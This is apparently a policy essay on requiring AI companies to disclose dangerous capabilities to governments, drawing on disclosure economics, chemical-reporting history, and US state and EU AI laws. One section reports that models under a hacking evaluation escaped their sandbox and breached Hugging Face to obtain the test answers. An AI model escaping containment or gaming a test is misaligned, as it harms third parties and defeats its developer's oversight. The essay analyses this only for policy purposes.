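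The economist Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year, and economists call it unravelling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains that the firm with the best news discloses first. This makes silence look a little worse, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and so on.

Silence about hazards can unravel in the same way. Suppose ten companies each make one product, with hazards running from 1 (nearly harmless) to 10. Officials know about all ten products, know that the companies have tested them, and can easily check anything a company says. A company that discloses bears a burden of inspections and delays equal to its product's hazard. Officials can't tell the silent companies apart, so each bears a burden equal to the silent group's average hazard.

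| Round | Products still silent | Average hazard | Products that then disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 1 to 5 |
| 2 | 6 to 10 | 8 | 6 and 7 |
| 3 | 8 to 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 and 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | none |

Only the maker of product 10 stays silent, so officials know exactly what it has. Grossman found that, under his assumptions, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

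The same reasoning would protect officials from true but misleading answers, such as the hypothetical executive's about her standard test. An official who heard it should assume the worst about any other test the company might have run. But he can do this only if he knows that other tests were possible and that the company probably ran them.

### What stops the unravelling

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the product exists. Officials who have never heard of a product can't conclude anything from its maker's silence, and AI companies use some models internally for months without announcing them. If officials in the example didn't know that product 10 existed, its maker would bear no burden, and the officials would think that product 9 was the most dangerous one on the market.

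Unravelling also stops when officials don't know whether a company has tested its product. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. Part of his answer was that investors can't be sure a silent manager has any news to share. Suppose the example also includes ten companies that have not tested their products. The average hazard of these products is also 5.5, and officials can't distinguish their makers from companies that are hiding a result. Products 1 to 6 still disclose. The silent group then consists of products 7 to 10 and the ten untested ones, with an average hazard of about 6.4. The maker of product 7 would bear a burden of 7 if it disclosed, which is more than the silent group's average, so it stays silent, as do the makers of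 products 8 to 10.

Officials now hear nothing about the four most dangerous products. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, wrote that firms concealing known risks "ride on the coattails" of firms that don't know their own. The companies that haven't tested their products are worse off as a result, since they bear a burden of 6.4 for products with an average hazard of 5.5. Even one untested company in the group lets the makers of products 9 and 10 conceal their risks.

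Disclosure may also be a burden in itself. Suppose all ten original companies have tested, but speaking adds 2 to each company's burden, perhaps because secrets leak or an export licence takes longer. The makers of products 1 to 5 still disclose. The maker of product 6 would bear a burden of 8 whether or not it spoke, so it has no reason to speak, and the makers of the more dangerous half of the products stay silent. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, found the same pattern in a model of the stock market, where managers disclose only news that is good enough. In 2026 AI companies had reason to think that speaking could add a lot to their burden.

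A company may not know whether a government will see its news as good. An intelligence agency might welcome a model that can break into networks, while an export-control office might restrict it. Research described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that silence can be the safest choice when a firm is unsure what its audience wants.

Finally, unravelling requires listeners to be suspicious enough of silence. Big Think reported on a laboratory experiment in which some players knew a secret number, could reveal it or stay silent, and gained when other players guessed high. When a player stayed silent, the guessers should have assumed the lowest number, but their average guess was above two, so players with low numbers benefited from hiding them. The researchers thought people would learn to distrust silence if they got "fast and precise feedback" on their mistakes. A shopper who buys bad cereal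 finds out as soon as they eat it, but an official who wrongly trusts a silent AI company may not find out for years, or may find out through an attack.

A government can fix some of these problems with a small amount of compulsion. It could require companies to disclose which products they have and which tests they have run, but let them withhold the results. Silence about a result would then be informative again, because officials would know the result existed. Officials would need the power to enforce this rule. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can certify that a firm is ignorant of its product's risks, but a state can subpoena records and make people testify under oath. The rule would not reduce the disadvantages of disclosure, however, and it would give a company that fears a bad result a new reason not to run the test.

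### Why a duty to report can reduce knowledge

A duty to report results gives companies an even stronger reason not to test. Suppose a test costs a company 2. There is a 70 per cent chance that it shows the product to be safe, which the company can advertise for a gain of 5. There is a 30 per cent chance that it reveals a hazard, which costs the company 10 if it has to report it and nothing if it can keep quiet. If the company may keep quiet, the test is worth

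*0.7 × 5 − 2 = 1.5*.

If it must report whatever it finds, the test is worth

*0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 − 2 = −1.5*.

The company therefore tests for the hazard only when disclosure is voluntary. Officials then hear about the safe results and can wonder about any results the company withholds. When disclosure is compulsory, officials hear nothing, and the company can't fix the hazard because it never learns about it.

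Polinsky and Shavell showed that the same thing happens in a more general model, where many firms face different testing costs. Firms test more when they are free to keep quiet, because they can withhold a bad result and because a firm that hasn't tested wants to clear itself of the suspicion that it is withholding one. But whatever information firms have, customers do better when firms must disclose it. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either rule could be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition for telling which.

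Shavell had earlier favoured compulsion much more strongly. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), he argued that people who are allowed to keep what they learn secret spend too much on finding things out, because some of that information only helps them profit at somebody else's expense. He favoured requiring sellers to disclose and thought that only buyers might need the freedom to stay silent. On that view, some of the tests that a reporting duty discourages were not worth running. But Shavell, like Kronman, was writing about buyers and sellers. A test that shows whether an AI model could help somebody make a pathogen matters mostly to third parties, so a company is likely to run too few such tests whether or not it has to disclose the results.

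The strength of the effect also depends on what the test measures. AI companies will measure how well their models write code whatever the law requires, because customers pay for that. They have less commercial reason to measure how much their models help with pathogens. A duty to report without a duty to test would therefore be most likely to discourage the tests that a security agency most wants to see. Reputation, fear of lawsuits and the consciences of staff still give companies reasons to run these tests, and several do so voluntarily.

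A duty to test removes the problem because the company in the example can no longer avoid a report by staying ignorant. It must spend the 2 on testing whatever it expects to find. On average it loses 1.5 compared with not testing, and officials get the result every time. Remedies that cost the company less might also work. If a government institute ran the test at its own expense, testing would be worth 0.5 to the company even with a duty to report. If the company paid for the test but reporting a hazard cost it less than 5 instead of 10, testing would again be worthwhile.

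Polinsky and Shavell agreed that compulsory disclosure would be best if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, but they doubted that regulators know enough to do so. They noted that American rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but needn't check whether the smoke is poisonous. An official writing a test for AI models would have to guess which abilities will matter, and a company could technically comply by prompting its model lazily and recording a low score. AI laws differ in whether they set any minimum for testing.

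### Lower fines for companies that report themselves

A company that has already broken a rule, for example by withholding a result it should have reported, must decide whether to report itself. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how much an agency should charge violators who do. Suppose the agency catches 20 per cent of violators and fines them 100 each. A violator who keeps quiet will pay 0.2 × 100, or 20, on average. If the agency charges 20 or slightly less to violators who report themselves, they will report. Breaking the rule still costs about the same, so about as many companies will obey it.

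A much lower charge would also bring in reports, but it would weaken deterrence. A company that could gain 15 by breaking the rule would not do so if it expected to pay 20. If companies that report themselves pay only 5, it will break the rule, report itself and keep the remaining 10.

When the agency sets the right charge, it saves the money it would have spent investigating companies that confess. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a certain 20 instead of risking a fine of 100. But the scheme depends on the agency's ability to catch companies that stay silent. If officials would discover only 1 per cent of hidden results about internal AI models, a silent company's expected fine would be 1, and no company would pay 20 to confess. The agency could lower the charge to 1, which would deter almost nobody, or raise the fine for hiding results to 2,000. It could also try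 to catch more violators through inspections or by protecting whistleblowers.

Old violations are different because they can no longer be deterred. A single surprise amnesty can therefore bring in reports of them without weakening deterrence much. The risk is that companies will then wait for another amnesty before reporting.

### Forty years of chemical reports

American chemicals law has included a duty close to capability disclosure since the 1970s. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They do not have to report if they know that EPA has already been adequately informed. The duty covers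 harm a chemical could do as well as harm it has done. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that it covers serious effects in tests of chemicals still at the research stage, even if the company believes that nobody is exposed to them. A similar rule for AI would cover models that a company never intended to release.

The section doesn't require proof. EPA wrote that information can reasonably support a conclusion well before anyone has established it. For example, a company that finds a significant increase in tumours in an animal study should consider reporting it at once. But when EPA reviewed enforcement cases, it found that some companies had weighed such findings against other evidence, decided that the risk was not real, and reported nothing. Some companies replied that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that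 its heavy penalties discouraged them from searching their old files.

In February 1991 EPA offered to let companies that audited their files and handed over what they should have reported pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million per company. Ordinary penalties could reach $25,000 a day. EPA described the offer as a one-time programme and warned that it would pursue companies that stayed out. After industry complained, it relaxed the terms in April. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991) extended the deadlines, promised a guide with about 150 worked examples, and dropped a clause under which companies agreed that their late reports were violations.

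Companies turned in more than 10,000 studies and reports. The law had been in force for 14 years, so a legal duty backed by large fines had left a great deal of information unreported. But the total probably overstates how much companies had unlawfully held back. A company reached the $1 million limit after 167 animal studies and could then submit more at no extra charge, each of them protected from later fines. EPA had worried in April that companies would see a "data dump" as their safest course. The effects of the lower fines, the threat and the clearer guidance can't be separated, because EPA introduced all three within a few months.

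The programme didn't end concealment. DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. According to EPA, the company had information about PFOA's risks as early as 1981, including evidence that it had passed from a pregnant worker to her foetus, and did not report it. EPA learned of this 20 years later from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's internal documents while suing the company. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that researchers had found PFOA in the blood of 95 per cent of Americans tested.

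In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called it the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. Seven of the eight alleged violations were failures to report under TSCA, according to ENR, a construction magazine. DuPont admitted no liability. It said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA (*DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*, 2005). The settlement was less than 1 per cent of the company's profit that year. Five years later DuPont paid another $3.3 million for failing to report possible health risks of other chemicals, and the Center for Public Integrity observed that EPA again expected companies to take the penalty as a warning.

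3M, which had supplied DuPont with PFOA, audited its own compliance with TSCA and told EPA what it found. In 2006 it agreed to pay about $1.5 million for 244 violations, including late reports of substantial risks. That is roughly $6,000 per violation, compared with about $1.3 million for each of DuPont's. The violations were not equally serious, so the gap doesn't measure the discount 3M received for reporting itself. But Kaplow and Shavell's theory does call for this kind of difference when a company is unlikely to be caught.

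Even a report that arrives on time may do little good. EPA (2025) announced that October that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices of chemical risks. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm, added that staff had flagged 920 of them as high interest and sent them to colleagues around the agency, so hundreds of potentially important warnings had gone unread. EPA has also struggled to act on what it knows. In the mid-1990s GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted only nine chemicals that EPA had controlled under TSCA as unreasonable risks. EPA had spent years preparing a ban on asbestos, but a court overturned most of it.

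TSCA is a good guide to how companies treat an unwelcome finding when the law leaves room for judgement, but it is a weaker guide to AI in other ways. An AI company may gain from announcing that its model is dangerously good at hacking, whereas no chemical company attracts customers by announcing that its product causes tumours. Toxicologists also have standard animal tests, which officials can repeat with a sample of the chemical, and EPA can order companies to carry out tests under section 4 of the Act. Nobody knows how many reportable findings are still in companies' files, so nobody can calculate from the record what share of them companies report because of the duty.

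### Confessions to the environmental regulator

EPA's Audit Policy of 1995 is also a standing invitation to disclose. A company that finds a violation of environmental law, promptly discloses it and fixes it can escape much of the fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, explained why companies might find this unattractive. EPA may still make them pay back whatever they saved by breaking the law, they can't be sure that it won't prosecute, and they must take whatever steps it chooses to prevent a repeat. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the cases that companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with violations that regulators detected. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* reports their finding that more than 90 per cent of the disclosed violations were failures of reporting or record-keeping.

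The researchers Jodi Short and Michael Toffel assembled data on the companies that used the policy. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the theory that companies report themselves when staying silent is risky and reporting brings little punishment.

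*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reached a different conclusion about inspections. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy in the two years to September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that regulators had caught. It found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased the use of the policy, though large companies used it more than small ones. The choice of comparison group may explain the difference. Regulators often catch companies by inspecting them, so the companies in the second group had probably been inspected more than ordinary companies, which would hide any effect of inspections on disclosure.

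Toffel and Short (2011) also found, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, that companies that had reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted enforcement away from them. The 2008 version of the paper was more cautious. It found good evidence that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer accidents that released toxic pollution, but only among facilities with clean records. Those with a history of violations showed no such improvement.

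A government that relaxes its scrutiny of every AI company that volunteers information could therefore misjudge some of them. However, these studies cover breaches of existing rules, and a company whose model turns out to be good at hacking has broken no rule. They also can't count violations that neither companies nor regulators revealed. The most relevant finding may be that companies openly invited to disclose violations mainly reported paperwork violations. An AI company could likewise keep sending officials minor reports, and an agency that judged the scheme by the number of reports would think it was working.

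### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. One commitment was to share information with governments and other companies about safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. There was no penalty for breaking it, and no one was assigned to check whether the companies kept it.

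In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 companies on documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed a year after the first group.

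All 16 companies received the point for publicly reporting what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, and Grossman would have predicted it because such abilities attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with the government. They earned it through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, direct access to their models. Testimony to Congress and sales to agencies did not count because the information had to be non-public.

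The other 14 companies may still have told the government something. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published, and a company might have briefed an agency in confidence or lacked permission to mention it. Readers can't tell whether a company that scored zero did nothing or did something and didn't disclose it publicly, just as officials can't tell untested products from those with hidden results. Some companies may also have had little to share. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and some later signatories hardly developed models at all.

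The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies made them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, took the top six places, but they may have behaved much the same without signing. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment, describing what they had done about each part and what they would not have done without the commitment. For information that has to stay secret, the government could confirm that it received a briefing without revealing its contents. Neither measure would establish that the briefing was complete. Officials can judge that only if they know what the company has tested.

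## What the law requires AI developers to report

In October 2023, three months after obtaining the first voluntary promises from AI companies, the White House imposed a reporting duty that lasted about a year. Three American states and the European Union have since created their own reporting duties, but most of the American duties apply only after a serious incident.

### The 2023 reporting rule

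Section 4.2 of President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the commerce secretary to require regular reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intention to. These were general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks such as helping amateurs make biological weapons or automating attacks on a wide range of computer systems. A model counted even if its safeguards stopped customers from using the dangerous ability.

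Companies had to report what models they were training or planned to train, who held the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model), and how they protected the models and weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Until NIST published guidance on these tests, the requirement covered any that companies had run on certain subjects, including biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to replicate itself.

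This was capability disclosure, since a company had to report a dangerous test result even if nothing had gone wrong and it had no plans to sell the model. But the interim rule covered only tests companies had chosen to run, which gave them a reason to run fewer.

The order used the amount of computing that went into training to determine which companies had to report, because it had to identify them before anyone knew what their models could do. Until the Commerce Department settled on a better test, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers know roughly how much computing they will use before training starts, so they can tell early whether they have to report. But as training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing, and a fixed threshold will miss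 some dangerous models.

The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to compel these reports. That September BIS proposed turning them into a quarterly survey. A company that planned to cross the threshold within six months would have had to notify BIS and then answer its questions within 30 days. BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The department did not publish the reports it had received, so outsiders can't tell whether companies disclosed more under the requirement than they had volunteered before.

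The legal basis for Biden's order was the Defense Production Act. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that this Act would let a president force companies to submit models for vetting. They note that officials normally use its information-gathering power to look for weak points in supply chains, by taking testimony or inspecting company records. A questionnaire about test results is closer to that use than a demand for the model is, so Biden's rule might have survived a lawsuit that a compulsory testing scheme would lose. No court ruled on it before Trump revoked the order.

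### Four laws compared

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

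The EU AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
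|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 2027 | Mostly starts January 2027 | In force |
| Trigger for an incident report | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Serious incident |
| Content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
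| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Without undue delay |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
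| Report due before any harm | Quarterly summary of risk assessments on internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Notice within two weeks that a model meets the systemic-risk condition |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. For other incidents, the bill that the Illinois legislature passed sets a 72-hour deadline, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by a Washington think tank, lists it as 15 days.

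The state laws kept Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk at a tenth of that, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS reported that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more above the European one. These counts are outside estimates, because developers rarely publish the true figures.

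The penalties differ even more. A company with yearly sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, but only up to $1 million for a first violation in any one of the states. If state officials discovered one in ten hidden incidents, the expected fine for hiding one would be at most $100,000. The states fine only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report an incident but would face no fine under these laws for failing to report it.

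### Duties that apply before any harm

Quarterly summaries are the states' main tool for learning about a danger early. Every three months, a large developer must send officials a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries can cover models the company has no plans to release. California lets the company choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, but in New York the state's office must agree to the change.

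The company also largely decides what to assess. SB 53 makes each large developer publish a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities and manages the risks of internal use. The state can fine a company for departing from its framework, including by skipping a test it promised. But the law sets no minimum list of tests, and a cautious lawyer would advise promising few. Officials also receive only a summary, which may not include the test results.

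When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. From 2028, Illinois will also require yearly independent audits. The auditors will check whether the company has followed the rules, including its own framework, and must have access to the unredacted documents. The state will receive a redacted copy of their report.

All three states also forbid developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This fills part of the gap that *Bronston* left in federal law. California could fine the company of the invented executive who gave an official only her standard test result, even though her answer was true. California and Illinois also protect some whistleblowers. If an employee whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents tells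 the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, the company may not retaliate.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk condition, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before training has finished. It doesn't reveal everything the model can do, but officials learn that a powerful model exists or is being developed, and they can then demand documents or access to it. If the developer refused to discuss the model, officials could also learn something from the refusal, as in Grossman's theory.

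The Act also requires developers of these models to evaluate them, so a company can't avoid learning about problems by not testing. But these duties may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. One of the Act's recitals exempts such models if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights in the EU. Some of the European rules might therefore not apply to the strongest unreleased models, although a company that uses one to build its products would have a weaker case for exemption.

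### How the EU code of practice works

The Act states these duties in broad terms. The details are in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, while other companies must convince the AI Office that their own methods are adequate.

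Under the code, a developer must report a model's risks and test results to the AI Office before putting the model on the European market. This is the strongest current duty to disclose a capability to a government before anyone has been hurt. The code also sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". CSIS lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

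The Commission has tried to make reporting less frightening. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. EPA made a similar concession to chemical companies in 1991. Such a concession doesn't stop a plaintiff who obtains a report from using the facts in it, but it removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise against reporting.

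### Testing the state definition on the Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

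In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), writing for the research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), asked whether state law required OpenAI to report the incident. All three states' laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, but only California's was in force in July.

The definition covers four kinds of event, and three of them require actual harm:

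- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so none of these applied. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer, even if nobody is harmed. The breach would count on that basis only if the models used deceptive techniques to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

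The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. This looks deceptive, but a model can get around restrictions without deceiving anyone, and these models may have just used every available means to complete the task. Arnold and Llerena point out that it's unclear from the public accounts whether the models tried to hide what they were doing.

**The test.** The breach happened during an evaluation that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking in a closed environment. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI wasn't testing whether the models would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably met. OpenAI could reply that rewarding a model for hacking also encourages it to escape its test environment.

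**Increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. The damage fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a catastrophe somewhat more likely. There is a decent argument that the breach met the condition, because the laws list unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and these models had done both on a small scale. But OpenAI could reasonably reject this argument, and Arnold and Llerena conclude only that it is unclear whether the state laws cover the breach.

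To know whether it must report, a company therefore has to decide whether its model deceived it and how much more dangerous the world has become. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need reports to answer such questions. American chemicals law sets a much lower threshold, requiring companies to report a substantial risk before anyone has proved it. A similar rule for AI would probably have covered the breach.

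California would have learned little even from a compulsory report. The form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and how quickly it warned Hugging Face. The summary OpenAI voluntarily published may have contained more than the law would have required.

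The European code fits the incident better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if no model deceived anyone or made a catastrophe more likely. The main doubt is whether the Act applied to models that OpenAI was still testing, particularly the unreleased one.

Other American laws cover parts of the problem. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists a federal rule that gives publicly traded companies four business days to disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and state laws on leaks of personal data. These duties protect investors and people whose data has leaked. A company that notices alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to report it under any of these laws.

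### How far governments can compel disclosure

Lawmakers could write broader reporting duties, but the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law about pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion. The law required licensed centres to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court held 5–4 that the law probably violated the First Amendment.

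The ruling still allows governments to require ordinary product disclosures. Under an earlier case, a government can generally make businesses provide purely factual and uncontroversial information about their own services if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. The abortion notice failed because it was about services the state provided and the subject was controversial. The Court added that it was not questioning long-established health and safety warnings.

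A federal appeals court applied these ideas to technology companies in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content, and the state would publish the reports. The court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express views on politically charged categories. California later agreed not to enforce them.

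A duty to report that a model broke into 31 of 50 test networks is much safer from legal challenge than either of those laws, since it concerns a measurable fact about the company's own product. A duty to explain how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe is more vulnerable because experts disagree about such risks, and a company could object that the state was making it endorse a disputed opinion. Legislators can reduce the danger of a challenge by asking for test results, methods and events, and leaving the conclusions to officials.

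A reporting requirement is also more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if the report is confidential. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to telling the securities regulator what shares it held. The court emphasised that the manager had to inform only the agency, not the public. But in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities name their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. The state had little need for most of the names and had carelessly published some of them. An agency that demands confidential information should therefore be able to show that it needs the information and can keep it secret.

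The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given EPA research data to get its pesticides approved, and it objected when the law let EPA publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it destroys their value.

Whether the government owed compensation depended on what it had promised. Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking of property. After 1978, the law gave companies notice that EPA might disclose safety data, and a company that applied anyway accepted those terms. The decision means that a government may have to pay if it breaks a promise of secrecy, but it doesn't let a company refuse to report.

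A later case shows that the legality of a disclosure requirement can depend on who will see the information. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the law would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation. The companies were already giving ingredient lists to the federal government in confidence.

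The state AI laws mostly avoid these problems. Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records laws. But the public therefore sees little of the most useful information and depends on officials to notice when a report is incomplete.

### Proposals for a better system

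Ball and Frazier prefer a voluntary system. In May 2026 they proposed that companies give CAISI a new model two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that the model threatened important computer systems, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which could use an existing emergency fund to help vulnerable organisations prepare. They expected companies to agree because no company wants to be blamed for a wave of attacks after avoiding a federal test. Their plan needs no new law, and they explain in more detail than most proposals do how a warning would reach a small hospital or a county election office.

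President Trump's June order adopted a similar approach. But neither scheme covers models that stay inside the company, and the Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing. Companies also have less reason to cooperate if they think the government can't compel them. Ball and Frazier argue that a voluntary system is the best way for companies to avoid a mandatory one. But they also argue that the president lacks the power to impose a mandatory system, so the threat of one would have to come from Congress.

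Arnold and Llerena want wider legal duties that would require developers to report unexpected events, advanced biological or cyber abilities, and failures in safety or security, whether or not anyone has been hurt. These duties would cover models that companies use only internally. A regulator with limited rulemaking power would adjust the reporting categories as officials learned what mattered, and could investigate when a report left something out.

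They would limit the burden by letting companies report most matters periodically and send only a short notice during an emergency. They would also set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies couldn't avoid reporting by skipping tests. The main weakness is that "unexpected" is a vague legal standard. A company may not know what would surprise a government, and after an incident almost everything looks as if it should have been reported. Clear rules could fix much of this but would need frequent revision.

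New York may soon try part of the idea, since its law lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements. Of the three states' laws, only New York's expressly allows officials to pass internal-use summaries to other governments. The California and Illinois laws provide for sharing incident reports with the federal government, but their sharing clauses don't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena argue that evidence of a national-security risk is much less useful if it stays in a state agency.

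*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written by thirteen authors led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, focuses on how to make SB 53 work. The authors support the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while public bodies check their claims. The law's effectiveness depends largely on which companies California decides to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and which incident reports the state prioritizes. The authors call the law a first step and want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another now works for Anthropic.

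They also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has called for attention to research automation too. The state laws cover this subject poorly because they define catastrophic risk by the deaths or damage that a single incident could cause. A company whose models had doubled the pace of its research would not have to report that unless it also saw a risk of such an incident. A specific reporting duty could cover the kind of evidence that METR examined at Anthropic. Companies guard that evidence closely because it could help their competitors, so a confidential report is much more practical than a public one.

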